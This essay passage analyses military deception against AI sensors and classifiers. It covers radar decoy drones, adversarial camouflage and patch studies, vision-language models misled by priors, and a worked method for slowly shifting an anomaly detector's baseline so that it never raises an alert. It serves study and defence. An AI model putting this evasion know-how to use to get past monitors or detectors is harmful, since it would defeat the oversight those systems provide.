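Imitating a target costs less when the sensor is radar, because a small object can give the return of a larger one. Russia's foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya drones carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar energy strongly back towards its source. Maurin (2026) writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that their radar signature is close enough to that of an armed Shahed or Geran attack drone for defenders to treat them as a threat. He cites press reports that half the drones in the swarms launched at Ukraine were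 decoys.

A decoy like this can work without anyone believing anything false. If half the drones are armed and a defending crew cannot tell which from the radar return, each drone has a 50 per cent chance of carrying a warhead. The crew may know this and still be right to shoot. The defender's cost depends on the weapon. Maurin puts a decoy at under $10,000 and a Western interceptor missile at several hundred thousand to several million. At $500,000 a shot, the defender spends at least 50 times what the attacker spent on the decoy. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, which may make a decoy cheaper to shoot down than to build.

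A camera that can resolve the airframe is an obvious second sensor, but it must be close enough and have daylight or thermal imaging. The drones are good evidence that a copied radar signature can drain a defender's resources, but weaker evidence about classifiers, because a crew or a simple tracking rule could respond to a strong radar return in the same way.

### Dummy soldiers and dummy launchers

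In November 2026, Russian forces began placing mannequins in military gear at false positions along roads in occupied territory, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). The mannequins represent mobile fire teams, small units that shoot at drones and that Ukrainian drones have attacked. Analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+, which published footage of the mannequins, thought they were "likely an attempt to counter" drones that find and attack targets by themselves.

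The analysts inferred this purpose from the pictures. A mannequin beside a road would also mislead a human pilot watching poor video, so its presence does not show whether the Russians meant to fool a pilot or a drone's software. The footage is good evidence that the mannequins exist, but not that the software mistook one for a soldier.

Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from December 2026, describes a deception probably aimed at people rather than a classifier. Russian troops left a dummy launcher in plain view near real equipment that they had hidden much better. This could exploit people's tendency to stop searching after finding one thing. A program that scores every part of an image does not stop in this way, but it might still miss the real equipment if it is well hidden.

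### What Maurin observed and what he proposes

Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the enemy commander. He fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, and his main example is a fake radio call in January 2025. His unit did not know who held a trench that its men were due to occupy, so he pretended to be inside it and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person and starting to check the trench. The Russians had been listening, and their reaction revealed that they held the position.

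This is direct evidence that a false signal changed people's behaviour, but Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys imitating tactical signatures, so he has a commercial reason to say that decoys fool machines. That makes his caution more believable.

He does offer two hypotheses about classifiers. The first is that a new decoy may fool a system initially, but the system will label it as a fake once developers have trained it on confirmed examples. The second is that even a decoy the system rejects may use up processing capacity or an analyst's attention. Both seem plausible, and an army could test both by recording a classifier's output as it introduced a new decoy. Accounts from the front rarely include such records, since the side that deploys the decoy cannot see the enemy's screen.

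### Disturbing a cue

A net, a pile of branches or an odd posture can make a real object look different from the classifier's training examples. The sensor still receives light or heat from the object, but the signal contains fewer of the features the classifier uses to assign the correct label.

The two-cue classifier shows how this can fail. Suppose a net hides a launcher's shape so well that the shape counts for neither label. On gravel, the background alone still contributes 2.94, which corresponds to a 95 per cent probability of "launcher", only about four points lower than without the net. If the crew moves the covered launcher onto grass, the background contributes −2.94 and the probability falls to 5 per cent. Changing the background therefore has a larger effect than adding the net, but the reverse would be true for a classifier that relied on shape. A deceiver who does not know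 the model can easily alter the wrong cue.

Disturbing a cue may also prevent identification without preventing detection. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of real military vehicles under foliage, netting and multispectral camouflage (material meant to work in other bands as well as visible light). The vehicles mostly remain plainly visible in these close-up, ground-level photographs, but similar types are hard to tell apart because the camouflage covers the details that distinguish them. This might satisfy a commander who wants to hide which type of howitzer is in a field, but it would not help one who wants to hide that anything is there.

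In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base. Observers first suggested that the tyres protected the aircraft from drones or confused missiles that match a stored image to the scene below. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, cited the tyres as an example of confusing computer vision and said many models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

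This explanation is plausible, because tyres on a wing break up its smooth outline and surface and, like the zebra stripes on Russian trucks, would rarely appear in training images. But the images show only that the tyres were there, and Moore's account gives no error rate for any model. It also does not establish why the Russians put them there, since the tyres could serve several purposes. Even if they confuse image classifiers, developers could add such pictures to the training data, and radar might still show the aircraft's overall shape.

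### The Marines and the robot

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether Marines could get past a robot's detection system. Paul Scharre retells the test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), from a DARPA official's account. Engineers spent six days training the system while Marines walked around the robot. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected from about 300 metres away, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

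The system had learned what walking people look like. Somersaults removed the upright posture and the gait, and the box covered nearly everything else. A human guard would probably have noticed the box, because boxes do not normally cross open ground. That judgement requires knowing what to expect of boxes as well as how to recognise people.

Unlike the tyres, this case has a known outcome, and the observer was definitely a machine. But it is an anecdote about eight people and one system after less than a week of training, so it does not show how often the same methods would beat a system trained on people crawling, carrying things and hiding behind objects. A thermal camera or a simple motion alarm might have detected the Marines regardless of how they looked.

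### Patterns that only the model responds to

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives the wrong answer. Many small changes can have a large effect if they all push the score in the same direction. Suppose a simple model adds up contributions from 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and gives a launcher a score of 5.14. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to see, and always in the direction that lowers the score:

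10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5

The score drops to 0.14, and the probability of "launcher" falls from 99.4 to 53 per cent. If the attacker chose each direction at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.05. This is why the altered picture can look like harmless noise to a person. Deep networks are more complicated than a single sum, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the same approach to work.

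An attacker outdoors cannot edit the enemy's image file, so researchers design strong patterns for a limited area, such as a car roof or a person's clothes. These patterns can be visible without seeming important. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns that use fixed colour palettes and resemble ordinary splinter camouflage for woodland, urban or desert settings, yet make several detectors worse at finding people. (A detector finds objects in a larger image and draws a box around each.)

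The effect depends on how well the pattern matches the model's weights. A different model has different weights, so the contributions may no longer reinforce each other. Distance is a separate problem, because fine details merge into a single pixel. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, for example, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured these limits in a simulated city. They placed a printable decal on a vehicle and counted how often a model missed a vehicle that it had found without the decal. A model that labels every pixel in an image missed 28.9 per cent of vehicles when the camera was within 10 degrees of straight overhead, and none beyond 60 degrees. For nearly overhead views, its miss rate fell from 69.1 per cent at camera heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6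 per cent at 50 to 63 metres.

The choice of model mattered just as much. The same decal made one pixel-labelling model miss 76.8 per cent of vehicles and another only 1.7 per cent. On four detectors, it caused failures in 2.9 to 5.3 per cent of cases, but an ordinary decal of the same size caused failures in 1.1 to 4.9 per cent. Without that comparison, a study would have attributed to the pattern an effect that came largely from having any decal on the roof.

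Two other simulation studies found similar limits on viewing angle and target model. In *ALLUDE* (2026), one fixed car texture completely defeated its intended detector in all nine weather conditions, but none of the textures compared kept the car hidden in every view from a moving camera. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that most earlier vehicle camouflage worked much worse from the side than from the front, rear or above. Patterns designed against one model also tended to fail on models with a different design. Designing a pattern against several dissimilar models reduced both problems.

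Colours printed to fool a camera give little control over a radar return, so an attack on radar needs different materials. Researchers have mostly proposed passive reflectors, but *SAIPAS* (2025) notes that nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack on a program that recognises vehicles in radar images. The Gerbera's lens is not such a demonstration, because it imitates a strong return and does not exploit a particular model's weights.

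### From the computer to a real car

The most informative outdoor test with successful patterns is still *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers put printed patterns on and around real cars, then filmed them from about 40 metres above a street and 60 metres above a car park. They measured how much the patterns lowered the detector's objectness score, its confidence that an object is present.

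| Pattern and place | Random pattern, on a computer | Designed pattern, on a computer | Designed pattern, on real cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof, street | 29% lower | 71% lower | 66–80% lower |
| Around the car, street | 22% lower | 81% lower | 25–57% lower |
| On the roof, car park | 51% lower | 88% lower | 25–79% lower |

On the street, the roof pattern worked almost as well on real cars as it had on a computer. The pattern around the car worked better than the roof pattern on a computer but worse outdoors, perhaps because small errors in placing it changed its position relative to the car. In the car park, the result depended heavily on the car. The white car's score fell by only 25 per cent, half the drop that a random pattern had caused on a computer. A car could still be detected after such a drop, since a score of 0.9 would fall to about 0.68, which would pass a threshold of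 0.5.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found a similar ranking in computer tests, where the pattern around the car produced an 85.5 per cent reduction and the one on the roof produced 72.6 per cent. Their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and contains the same figures as that study, so it should not count as a second outdoor trial.

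Shrestha and colleagues also tested their decal physically, on two die-cast model vehicles. They photographed each vehicle with and without the decal, at distances that imitated flight at full scale. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, the decal never caused the detector to miss a vehicle. With 95 per cent confidence, its true success rate in these conditions is below 13.3 per cent. The decal had succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time in simulation, and at that rate there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of 21 failures in a row (0.879²¹ ≈ 0.07). The trial therefore shows that the decal was not highly effective, but it does not show that printing destroyed its effect. The one physical success came at a shorter distance than any in the simulation, which is consistent with height being important.

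Decals are hard to design partly because the same one has to work on every vehicle and from every position. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 simulated images, without limits on colour or detail, the patterns erased an average of 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single unrestricted pattern for all vehicles erased only 6.5 per cent. Striking pictures of a vanished vehicle may therefore come from patterns tailored to a single image, which an army could not use on a moving truck.

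Camouflage has performed better in some physical tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that every camouflaged sample defeated the detector in a test with 3D-printed cars. But a projector supplied the pattern, and the camera stood close to the projector's line of sight to keep distortion small. That is much easier than painting a vehicle and viewing it from an aircraft. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that printed camouflage for people remained effective outdoors through changes of pose, angle and distance, so camouflage does not always become much less effective in the real world. Its attack scores against eight detectors still ranged from about 40 to 96 out of 100.

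By contrast, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, called their physical patches "entirely ineffective". They filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), and tested four versions of a detector. The greater height may explain some of the difference from Du and colleagues' results. Preparation may also explain some of it, because Du and colleagues designed their patterns with images of the street and car park where they tested them, whereas Hartnett and colleagues used existing image collections and tested in a new place. Some of Hartnett and colleagues' evaluation was qualitative, and they did not try to cover every kind of patch or model.

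An attacker who knows the model and the scene can design a better patch, but an army rarely has the enemy's software to test patches on. Hartnett and colleagues therefore suggest comparing patches with simpler decoys and camouflage. An army can use a camouflage net without a copy of the enemy's model, and the net can also hide a vehicle from people.

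## Machines that do have expectations

A basic classifier takes one image and scores it against a fixed list of labels, without estimating what the enemy is likely to do. Many other systems have something closer to an expectation. A detector can learn that some objects are rare or belong in certain places, and a monitoring program can learn what a normal week looks like. A model trained on much of the internet has learned a lot about what things are usually like. A deceiver may be able to use these expectations much as the Allies used the German belief that the invasion would come at Calais.

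### Priors in a detector's score

Logistic regression adds a constant to the weighted contributions of the cues. In the two-cue example, launchers and trucks were equally common in training, so the constant was zero. Suppose instead that the training images contained one launcher for every 19 trucks, with both cues as reliable as before. Training would then set the constant to the logarithm of those odds:

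ln(1/19) ≈ −2.94

A launcher shape on gravel now scores 5.14 − 2.94 = 2.20, which lowers the probability of "launcher" from 99.4 to 90 per cent. If the ground gives no information, the shape alone scores 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, which lowers the probability to 32 per cent, so the classifier labels the vehicle a truck.

The constant is the prior odds of Bayes' rule in another form, and it improves accuracy as long as launchers stay that rare. But it does not change when the enemy brings up more of them. At a site where half the vehicles are launchers, the launcher shape should give a 90 per cent probability of a launcher instead of 32. The classifier cannot make this correction itself, but developers who know the new proportions can make it without retraining, by adding the difference between the new and old log odds to the score. An analyst who reads that an air defence brigade has arrived can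 make a similar correction at once.

Prior odds can also depend on the scene. Suppose an aircraft is 20 times as likely as anything else of its size to produce a certain outline. On an airfield, where the prior odds of an aircraft might be 9 to 1, the outline raises them to 180 to 1, a probability of 99.4 per cent. In a forest clearing, with prior odds of 1 to 99, the same outline gives a probability of only 17 per cent. An air force could exploit this by parking real aircraft among trees and dummies on the runway.

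Developers can supply such odds from a map, or a deep network can learn them from the surroundings. What the network learns is a useful prior as long as objects and their surroundings are still related in the same way, but otherwise it is a background shortcut. Such a prior resembles an analyst's knowledge of how units usually deploy, though it contains nothing about what a particular enemy plans to do next week.

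### Detectors that learn what is normal

Armed forces also want machines that notice changes in behaviour. DARPA's *Semantically Aware ISR*, a programme page about video from small drones, lists questions that operators want answered, such as whether a gathering fits the earlier "pattern of life" at a place, or whether the way people enter and leave a building has changed in the last 20 minutes. A fixed list of labels cannot cover such questions, because the answers depend on what was normal before.

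An anomaly detector learns a normal pattern and raises an alert when new data departs from it. In an essay for The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, Jacob Simpson (2020) considers how to deceive a large system of this kind, which he calls a sensing grid. Separate programs process images, text and signals, and another program combines their output into one picture. Others predict the enemy's actions and recommend a response, so an early error affects every later step. Simpson thinks the weakest point is where the system sorts activity, such as the number of flights or radar signals, into normal behaviour and outliers.

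A deceiver who knows what level of activity triggers an alert can stay just below it. Simpson's example is an enemy system that treats a sudden rise in Australian transport flights as a sign of attack. If the system keeps learning from live data, the deceiver can also change what the system treats as normal. Simpson compares this with "slow attacks" on computer networks, in which an intruder increases activity so gradually that the security software learns to accept it.

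A simple detector shows how this works. Suppose it has learned an average of 20 flights a day and raises an alert when a day's count is more than 12 above the average. After each day, it moves the average 5 per cent of the way towards that day's count. A jump from 20 to 60 flights sets off an alert immediately. Now suppose the air force adds one flight every two days, or half a flight a day. The average follows, and the gap between the two settles at about:

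0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 flights

That is below 12, so the detector never raises an alert. After 80 days, the air force is flying 60 times a day, and an operation that needs 60 flights no longer looks unusual. The German jamming before the Channel breakout of 1942 worked on British radar operators in a similar way, but a deceiver who knows the detector's settings can calculate the fastest increase that won't trigger an alert.

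To carry out this deception, the air force has to fly or fake about 1,600 extra flights over those 80 days. Developers can slow it down by having the average move only 1 per cent of the way each day. The same increase then takes most of a year, but the detector also gives false alarms for longer after any harmless change. A second detector that always compared the count with the original 20 flights would raise an alert within a month. An analyst might also notice the trend, but the American analysts of 1973 who compared each day's reports with the previous day's made roughly the same mistake as the moving-average detector.

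Simpson reports no experiment to support his argument about how such systems could fail. He also assumed that, for the foreseeable future, machines would not understand the context of what they observed. That assumption now looks weak, since current models can describe the context of a scene in some detail. But his argument about slow change doesn't depend on that assumption, because any system that updates its baseline for what is normal from data the enemy controls has this weakness to some degree.

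### A life history for a decoy phone

In September 2026, the Pentagon asked small companies to design decoys for machines that learn patterns of life. According to Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026), the problem is mobile phones' "digital exhaust", such as their locations and device identifiers. An enemy with access to a foreign phone network can learn people's daily routines and look for changes that suggest a mission or an important visitor. It can also identify sensitive sites from where many phones gather or where phones fall silent.

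The Pentagon wants a box that produces the phone signals of several invented people, or "personas". Each box should support at least two personas, and eventually four or more, weigh less than two pounds and run for up to 36 hours on its battery. The signals must imitate realistic patterns of life well enough to defeat basic traffic analysis at first, and eventually behavioural tracking by advanced AI. Companies would first produce a design and algorithms, then a prototype, and finally boxes the size of a Wi-Fi router for teams and the size of a puck for individuals. The request does not specifically mention phone conversations by the personas.

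These personas need a history because the observer has an expectation. A phone that first appears on the night of a raid is an anomaly, while one that has gone to the same canteen every morning for a month looks ordinary. The invented radio traffic of Patton's army group served a similar purpose in 1944, but it had to persuade people that an army existed. The phones only have to reproduce the ordinary pattern that a program has learned, so that it detects no change.

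Suppose 150 soldiers leave a base at night with their phones off. Keeping the apparent number of phones constant would take 75 boxes with two personas each, or 38 with four. Someone would have to recharge the boxes during any deception longer than a day and a half. The personas in one box would also always move together, which a program that compared movements might detect. Soldiers who share a truck also move together, but they eventually separate to sleep. The companies had until 21 October to apply. The requirements describe what the Pentagon hopes to buy, so they are not evidence that the method works.

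### Animals with an extra leg

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Its training gives it general knowledge, for instance that dogs have four legs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a picture contradicts such knowledge. They used an image generator to make side views of well-known animals and add one leg to each, then removed unclear pictures by hand. This left 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. They asked five leading models, in neutral words, how many legs each animal had. The models had made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures, but they were right only 2.12 per cent of the time on the altered animals.

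The researchers made similar changes to logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and added a set of patterned grids. Average accuracy over all seven subjects was 17.05 per cent. In 75.7 per cent of cases, the models gave the answer that matched the familiar version or the surrounding pattern.

The information about the extra leg was present inside such models. A simple classifier got the leg count right 95.26 per cent of the time using the output of a vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model to use. Backgrounds also seem to matter, since removing or changing them raised accuracy on all subjects from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent and halved the share of expected answers.

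Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on details in the image improved accuracy only slightly. Showing them examples of altered animals, such as pumas with five legs, did not help. Some models' replies expressed doubt about the examples, much as the German officers refused to believe that their agent had changed sides.

Some of the tasks, such as counting the rows of a game board, were hard for reasons other than prior knowledge. People working under a time limit scored about 45 to 96 per cent on the benchmark, so the figure of 17.05 per cent overstates the effect of prior knowledge alone. The animal pictures are a better guide to that effect because counting to five is easy.

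### How the 2026 models do

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test with mostly small numbers. It contains 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and one with parts missing or added, such as a car with six wheels or a giraffe with five heads. Sixteen models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, chose from four possible counts. They averaged 91.6 per cent correct on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. When they were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77 per cent of the time. Poor counting alone would have spread the errors across the wrong options.

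Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored only 47.5 per cent on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, a model anyone can download, scored 64.6 per cent on the altered pictures. A developer who tested only on ordinary pictures would have learned little about which model relied on the parts shown and which on the usual number.

The models gave the usual number in 64 to 67 per cent of cases when a part was missing, but in only 22 to 36 per cent when there were extra parts. People also failed to notice what was missing in Fischhoff's experiment with the incomplete diagrams. If the result carries over to military equipment, a dummy launcher that lacks a part may be safer than one with something extra, though the experiment on the models did not include launchers.

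The researchers tried several ways to make the models use the picture more:

| Change | Models tested | Gain on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warning that some images are altered and counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Letting the model reason before it answers | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increasing the internal weight given to the parts | 14 | 3.3 points |

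People scored 97.5 per cent on the altered pictures. This slightly overstates how well one person would do, because it is based on the majority answer of 25 people who each saw the picture for a few seconds, while each model answered alone. The researchers also switched reasoning off in the main test and measured its effect only on four downloadable models, so the commercial models might do better in normal use. Nor can the test be used to measure progress since 2025, because it offers four options and adds several parts at once, which probably makes it easier than Vo and colleagues' test.

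*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of error in commercial models too, in tests covering missing objects, counts, clothing, everyday products and brain scans. GPT-5 scored 78.3 per cent on original images and 46.7 per cent on altered ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7 to 46.6 per cent. The questions deliberately reminded the models of what is usual, so this is more a stress test than an estimate of everyday error.

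The brain scan task is the most like an analyst's work. Sun and colleagues took a scan from one type of imaging and replaced the tumour region with the same region from another type. A model had to notice that the tumour did not match the tissue around it, much as an imagery analyst might notice a launcher with the wrong heat signature for its surroundings. The researchers also gave the models boxes, enlarged sections and outlines that pointed to the altered region without explaining it. Crops and enlargements helped the two commercial models, but they had little effect on several downloadable models or made them perform worse.

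Newer models make few errors on simple questions in general. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the best five of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent of questions right on a single try, though only 85.8 per cent when they had to answer consistently across related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The questions were not designed to contradict prior knowledge, so a model could do well on the exam and still miscount the legs of an altered animal. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that older models' failure rates apply to the best ones now.

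### When the prior deserves to win

Following a strong prior is often correct. Suppose that one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and that a model's internal evidence about the number is right 95 per cent of the time. Evidence for five legs then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19:

1/9,999 × 19 ≈ 0.0019

The probability of five legs is still only 0.2 per cent, so the model should answer "four". In ordinary photographs, nearly every apparent fifth leg would be something else, perhaps a tail or part of another dog behind the first. In a test where half the pictures have an extra leg, the same evidence makes five legs 95 per cent likely, so the model should answer "five". A prior learned from ordinary pictures fails when somebody chooses the pictures to contradict it, as a deceiver does.

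On this view, the error occurs because the training data no longer match the conditions of use, as when the classifier still relied on gravel after it moved to a new place. A good deal of human error has the same cause. The Israeli belief about air power, for example, was well supported until Egypt planned an attack that did not need air power.

A sensible observer should change a prior on being told that it no longer applies, however. A model that took the warning in *CounterCount* to mean that even one picture in ten had an extra leg would start from odds of 1 to 9:

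1/9 × 19 ≈ 2.1

That is a probability of 68 per cent, enough to answer "five". But the warning raised average accuracy only from 49.5 to 53.8 per cent. The 95 per cent figure comes from a different set of models, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many models have something less flexible than a Bayesian prior. Warnings also did little to help the people in Alpert and Raiffa's experiment, although people shown the altered pictures hardly needed one.

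### Reports that a model reads together

Simpson imagined separate programs for text, images and signals, with another to fuse their results. A language model can read many reports together and write one assessment, and a vision-language model can use the images as well. Such a model has general knowledge from training, but it can also form an expectation from the reports. A deceiver who writes some of the reports can influence that expectation without altering the training data.

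Vo and colleagues' grids test this on a very small scale. The number of circles or tally marks in each cell rose regularly from the edge to the centre, except in one cell. The researchers had invented the grids, so the models could not have remembered the right numbers from training. Accuracy on the cell that broke the pattern was 22.44 per cent, and 56.02 per cent of the wrong answers were the number that the pattern predicted. The surrounding cells had apparently created an expectation strong enough to override what that cell contained.

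A planner with several double agents would like an enemy's model to dismiss the one true report in the same way. But an intelligence file is very different from a grid, because its reports have dates and named sources that a model can compare. None of the picture experiments included a file of conflicting reports, so they don't show how often a model would dismiss the true one.

Text can also affect how a model interprets a picture. When Vo and colleagues wrote the name of the familiar subject, such as "Adidas", on the altered image, accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. *Words or Vision*, an earlier study cited by Sun and colleagues, found that models may rely too heavily on text when it disagrees with an image. If so, an agent's report of a missile battery could make a model more likely to mistake a wooden decoy for a real one. But when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words like "parrot"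 with "animal" in their questions, it made almost no difference, because the picture alone was enough to prompt the usual number.

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a language model reads independent reports should not affect its final odds, because their likelihood ratios multiply to the same product in any order. An earlier verdict should not affect the odds either, unless it contains information that the reports do not. A program that did this multiplication would show neither order effects nor anchoring. A language model, however, normally produces its answer from the whole text it is given, including the order and wording of the reports and any conclusion already written there.

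A researcher could easily adapt Tolcott's experiment with army analysts by giving a model the same three batches of balanced reports in hundreds of different orders, with a first verdict added in half the trials. If the final probability changed with the order, the model would show an order effect. If the probability moved towards the verdict, the model would show anchoring. If the model gave less weight to reports against the verdict than to equally strong reports for it, it would show something like confirmation bias. The model could start each trial in an identical state, whereas Tolcott could not test the same analyst twice because the analyst would remember the reports.

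A consistent false story can mislead even a model that calculates perfectly. A model that treated Garbo's and Brutus's reports as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios would be as wrong as a German analyst who did the same. The model could compare thousands of messages for signs of common authorship faster than the Germans could, but a capable deceiver could also use a model to give each agent a different style.

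### No reputation to protect

In *CounterCount*, models also resemble people to some extent in how the error happens. The researchers measured attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the input affects the next step. One model gave the parts to be counted 35.2 per cent more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and another gave them 19.6 per cent more. This resembles the finding by Cheikes and colleagues that people usually read contrary evidence correctly but give it too little weight. But artificially increasing the attention gained only 3.3 points, so low attention can only be part of the cause.

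Unlike Heuer's analysts or the German intelligence officers in Madrid, a model has no career or pride to protect when it contradicts last week's estimate. Its weights usually do not change between runs, so last week's reports affect its answer only if somebody includes them in the input again.

Heuer could only recommend that analysts put aside their earlier judgements and start again. An agency using a model can open a new session and give it the evidence without the earlier conclusions.

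A model keeps what it learned in training when a new session starts. When Vo and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, average accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. Five runs of one model will therefore tend to share the same wrong expectation, which makes them a poor substitute for five analysts with different backgrounds. Some machines also keep information from earlier work. The flight detector carries its average from one day to the next, and an agency that stores a model's old assessments and feeds them back in gives it the equivalent of a published estimate.

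An agency's own beliefs can also enter a system through its training data. Simpson points out that no real data exist for future wars, so developers have to simulate them using intelligence assessments of the enemy. He therefore suggests encouraging the enemy to believe something false before it trains its system. If Israel had trained a warning system in 1972 on simulated wars in which Egypt never attacked without control of the skies, the system would have learned the same mistaken belief as the analysts it was supposed to check, even though it would have had no reputation to protect in October 1973.

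## Whether machines are easier to deceive than people

Consider an invented case. An army sets up a dummy air defence battery, and the enemy does not know that the army owns dummies. Both of the enemy's observers therefore treat the dummy's signature as 20 times more probable if a real battery is there than if it is not. One observer is a classifier trained on equal numbers of batteries and other objects. It starts from even odds, so it gives a 95 per cent probability of a battery wherever the dummy stands. The other is an analyst, who starts from what seems likely at that particular site:

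| Site of the signature | Analyst's prior odds | Analyst's probability | Classifier's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst expects a battery | 4 to 1 | 99% | 95% |
| Analyst finds a battery implausible | 1 to 9 | 69% | 95% |
| Analyst thinks a battery nearly impossible | 1 to 99 | 17% | 95% |

The classifier is easier to fool with a dummy at an implausible site and slightly harder to fool with one at an expected site. If the battery is real and its owner has put it where the enemy thinks no battery could operate, the calculations are the same, but the analyst's 17 per cent is now the mistake. The classifier is therefore much harder to deceive when the deception depends on the enemy dismissing true evidence.

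These differences matter only if they change what someone does. A commander who strikes any target judged more than 50 per cent likely to be real will waste a missile on the dummy at the implausible site, whether the analyst or the classifier reports it. If the threshold is 90 per cent, only the classifier's report will lead to a wasted missile. The deceiver also chooses the site, and one who knows where the enemy expects batteries will put the dummy there. The classifier's weakness therefore mainly helps a deceiver who does not know where the enemy expects batteries or cannot put the dummy there.

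A classifier may be easier to deceive than a person because it may not check whether an object makes sense where it is, it repeats its errors, and it shares any flaw with every other copy of the same software. Simpson adds that a model may be easier to exploit than a human if the enemy knows it well. However, a classifier may be harder to deceive in other ways, since it does not get distracted, has no personal stake in earlier estimates, and can use sensors that detect what people cannot see.

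### Whether the object makes sense where it is

The classifier's lack of a plausibility test is a weakness. Suppose the signature appears on 80 per cent of real batteries and 4 per cent of other objects, which gives the ratio of 20, and that ten of every 100 objects at implausible sites are real batteries. Among those 100 objects, it would then appear on eight batteries and about four other objects, so 69 per cent of the objects that show it would be real. The analyst's figure is therefore right, and the classifier's 95 per cent is much too high.

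But the test does not detect dummies. If the enemy added ten good dummies at these sites, eight of them would show the signature too, and only 41 per cent of the objects that show it would be real. The analyst's 69 per cent would then be too high as well. Knowing that a site is implausible makes the analyst more cautious about everything there, including the real batteries.

A classifier given the analyst's odds would also report 69 per cent at the implausible site, but 17 per cent for the real battery at the "impossible" site, so no single setting is best against both kinds of deception.

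### The same pictures, judged by people and models

When researchers show people and models the same pictures, the two often give different weight to the same features. The invented case left out this difference by assuming that both observers give the signature the same weight.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared 60 people with classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. The researchers took four of these classifiers, two at a time, and assigned each of the pair a different label, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the inputs to an image generator until the generator produced a picture for which each classifier gave its own label a high probability. They made 1,008 such pictures, and ten people chose between the two labels for each one.

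Each classifier matched a person's choice only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on pictures made to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority view of the other nine people matched that choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. Part of this result follows from the design. Because the two classifiers always disagree, a person who agrees with one must disagree with the other, so the two agreement rates must average 50 per cent. But one classifier could have scored 86 per cent and the other 14, and none came close to that. The classifiers matched people's choices no better on the pictures about which all ten people agreed.

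These pictures have no correct label, so the experiment measured disagreement between people and classifiers, not error. It still shows that a search can find pictures that people see one way and a classifier another, even when the classifier has been trained to resist tampering. The search used only the classifiers' output probabilities, so it can be run without a copy of the model. However, each run could try up to 11,000 candidate pictures, and an army can rarely submit that many to an enemy's system.

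People and models also make different errors on pictures with ordinary distortions such as blur, noise and low contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed an existing set of tests with 65 distortion settings. They sorted the settings by how hard people found them and compared which pictures each person and model got wrong. No model's errors resembled people's as closely as people's resembled one another's. Vision-language models were consistently among the closest. Convolutional networks made errors fairly similar to people's under moderate distortion, but their errors had little in common with people's under severe distortion. Only four people saw each setting, so the human comparison is rather rough.

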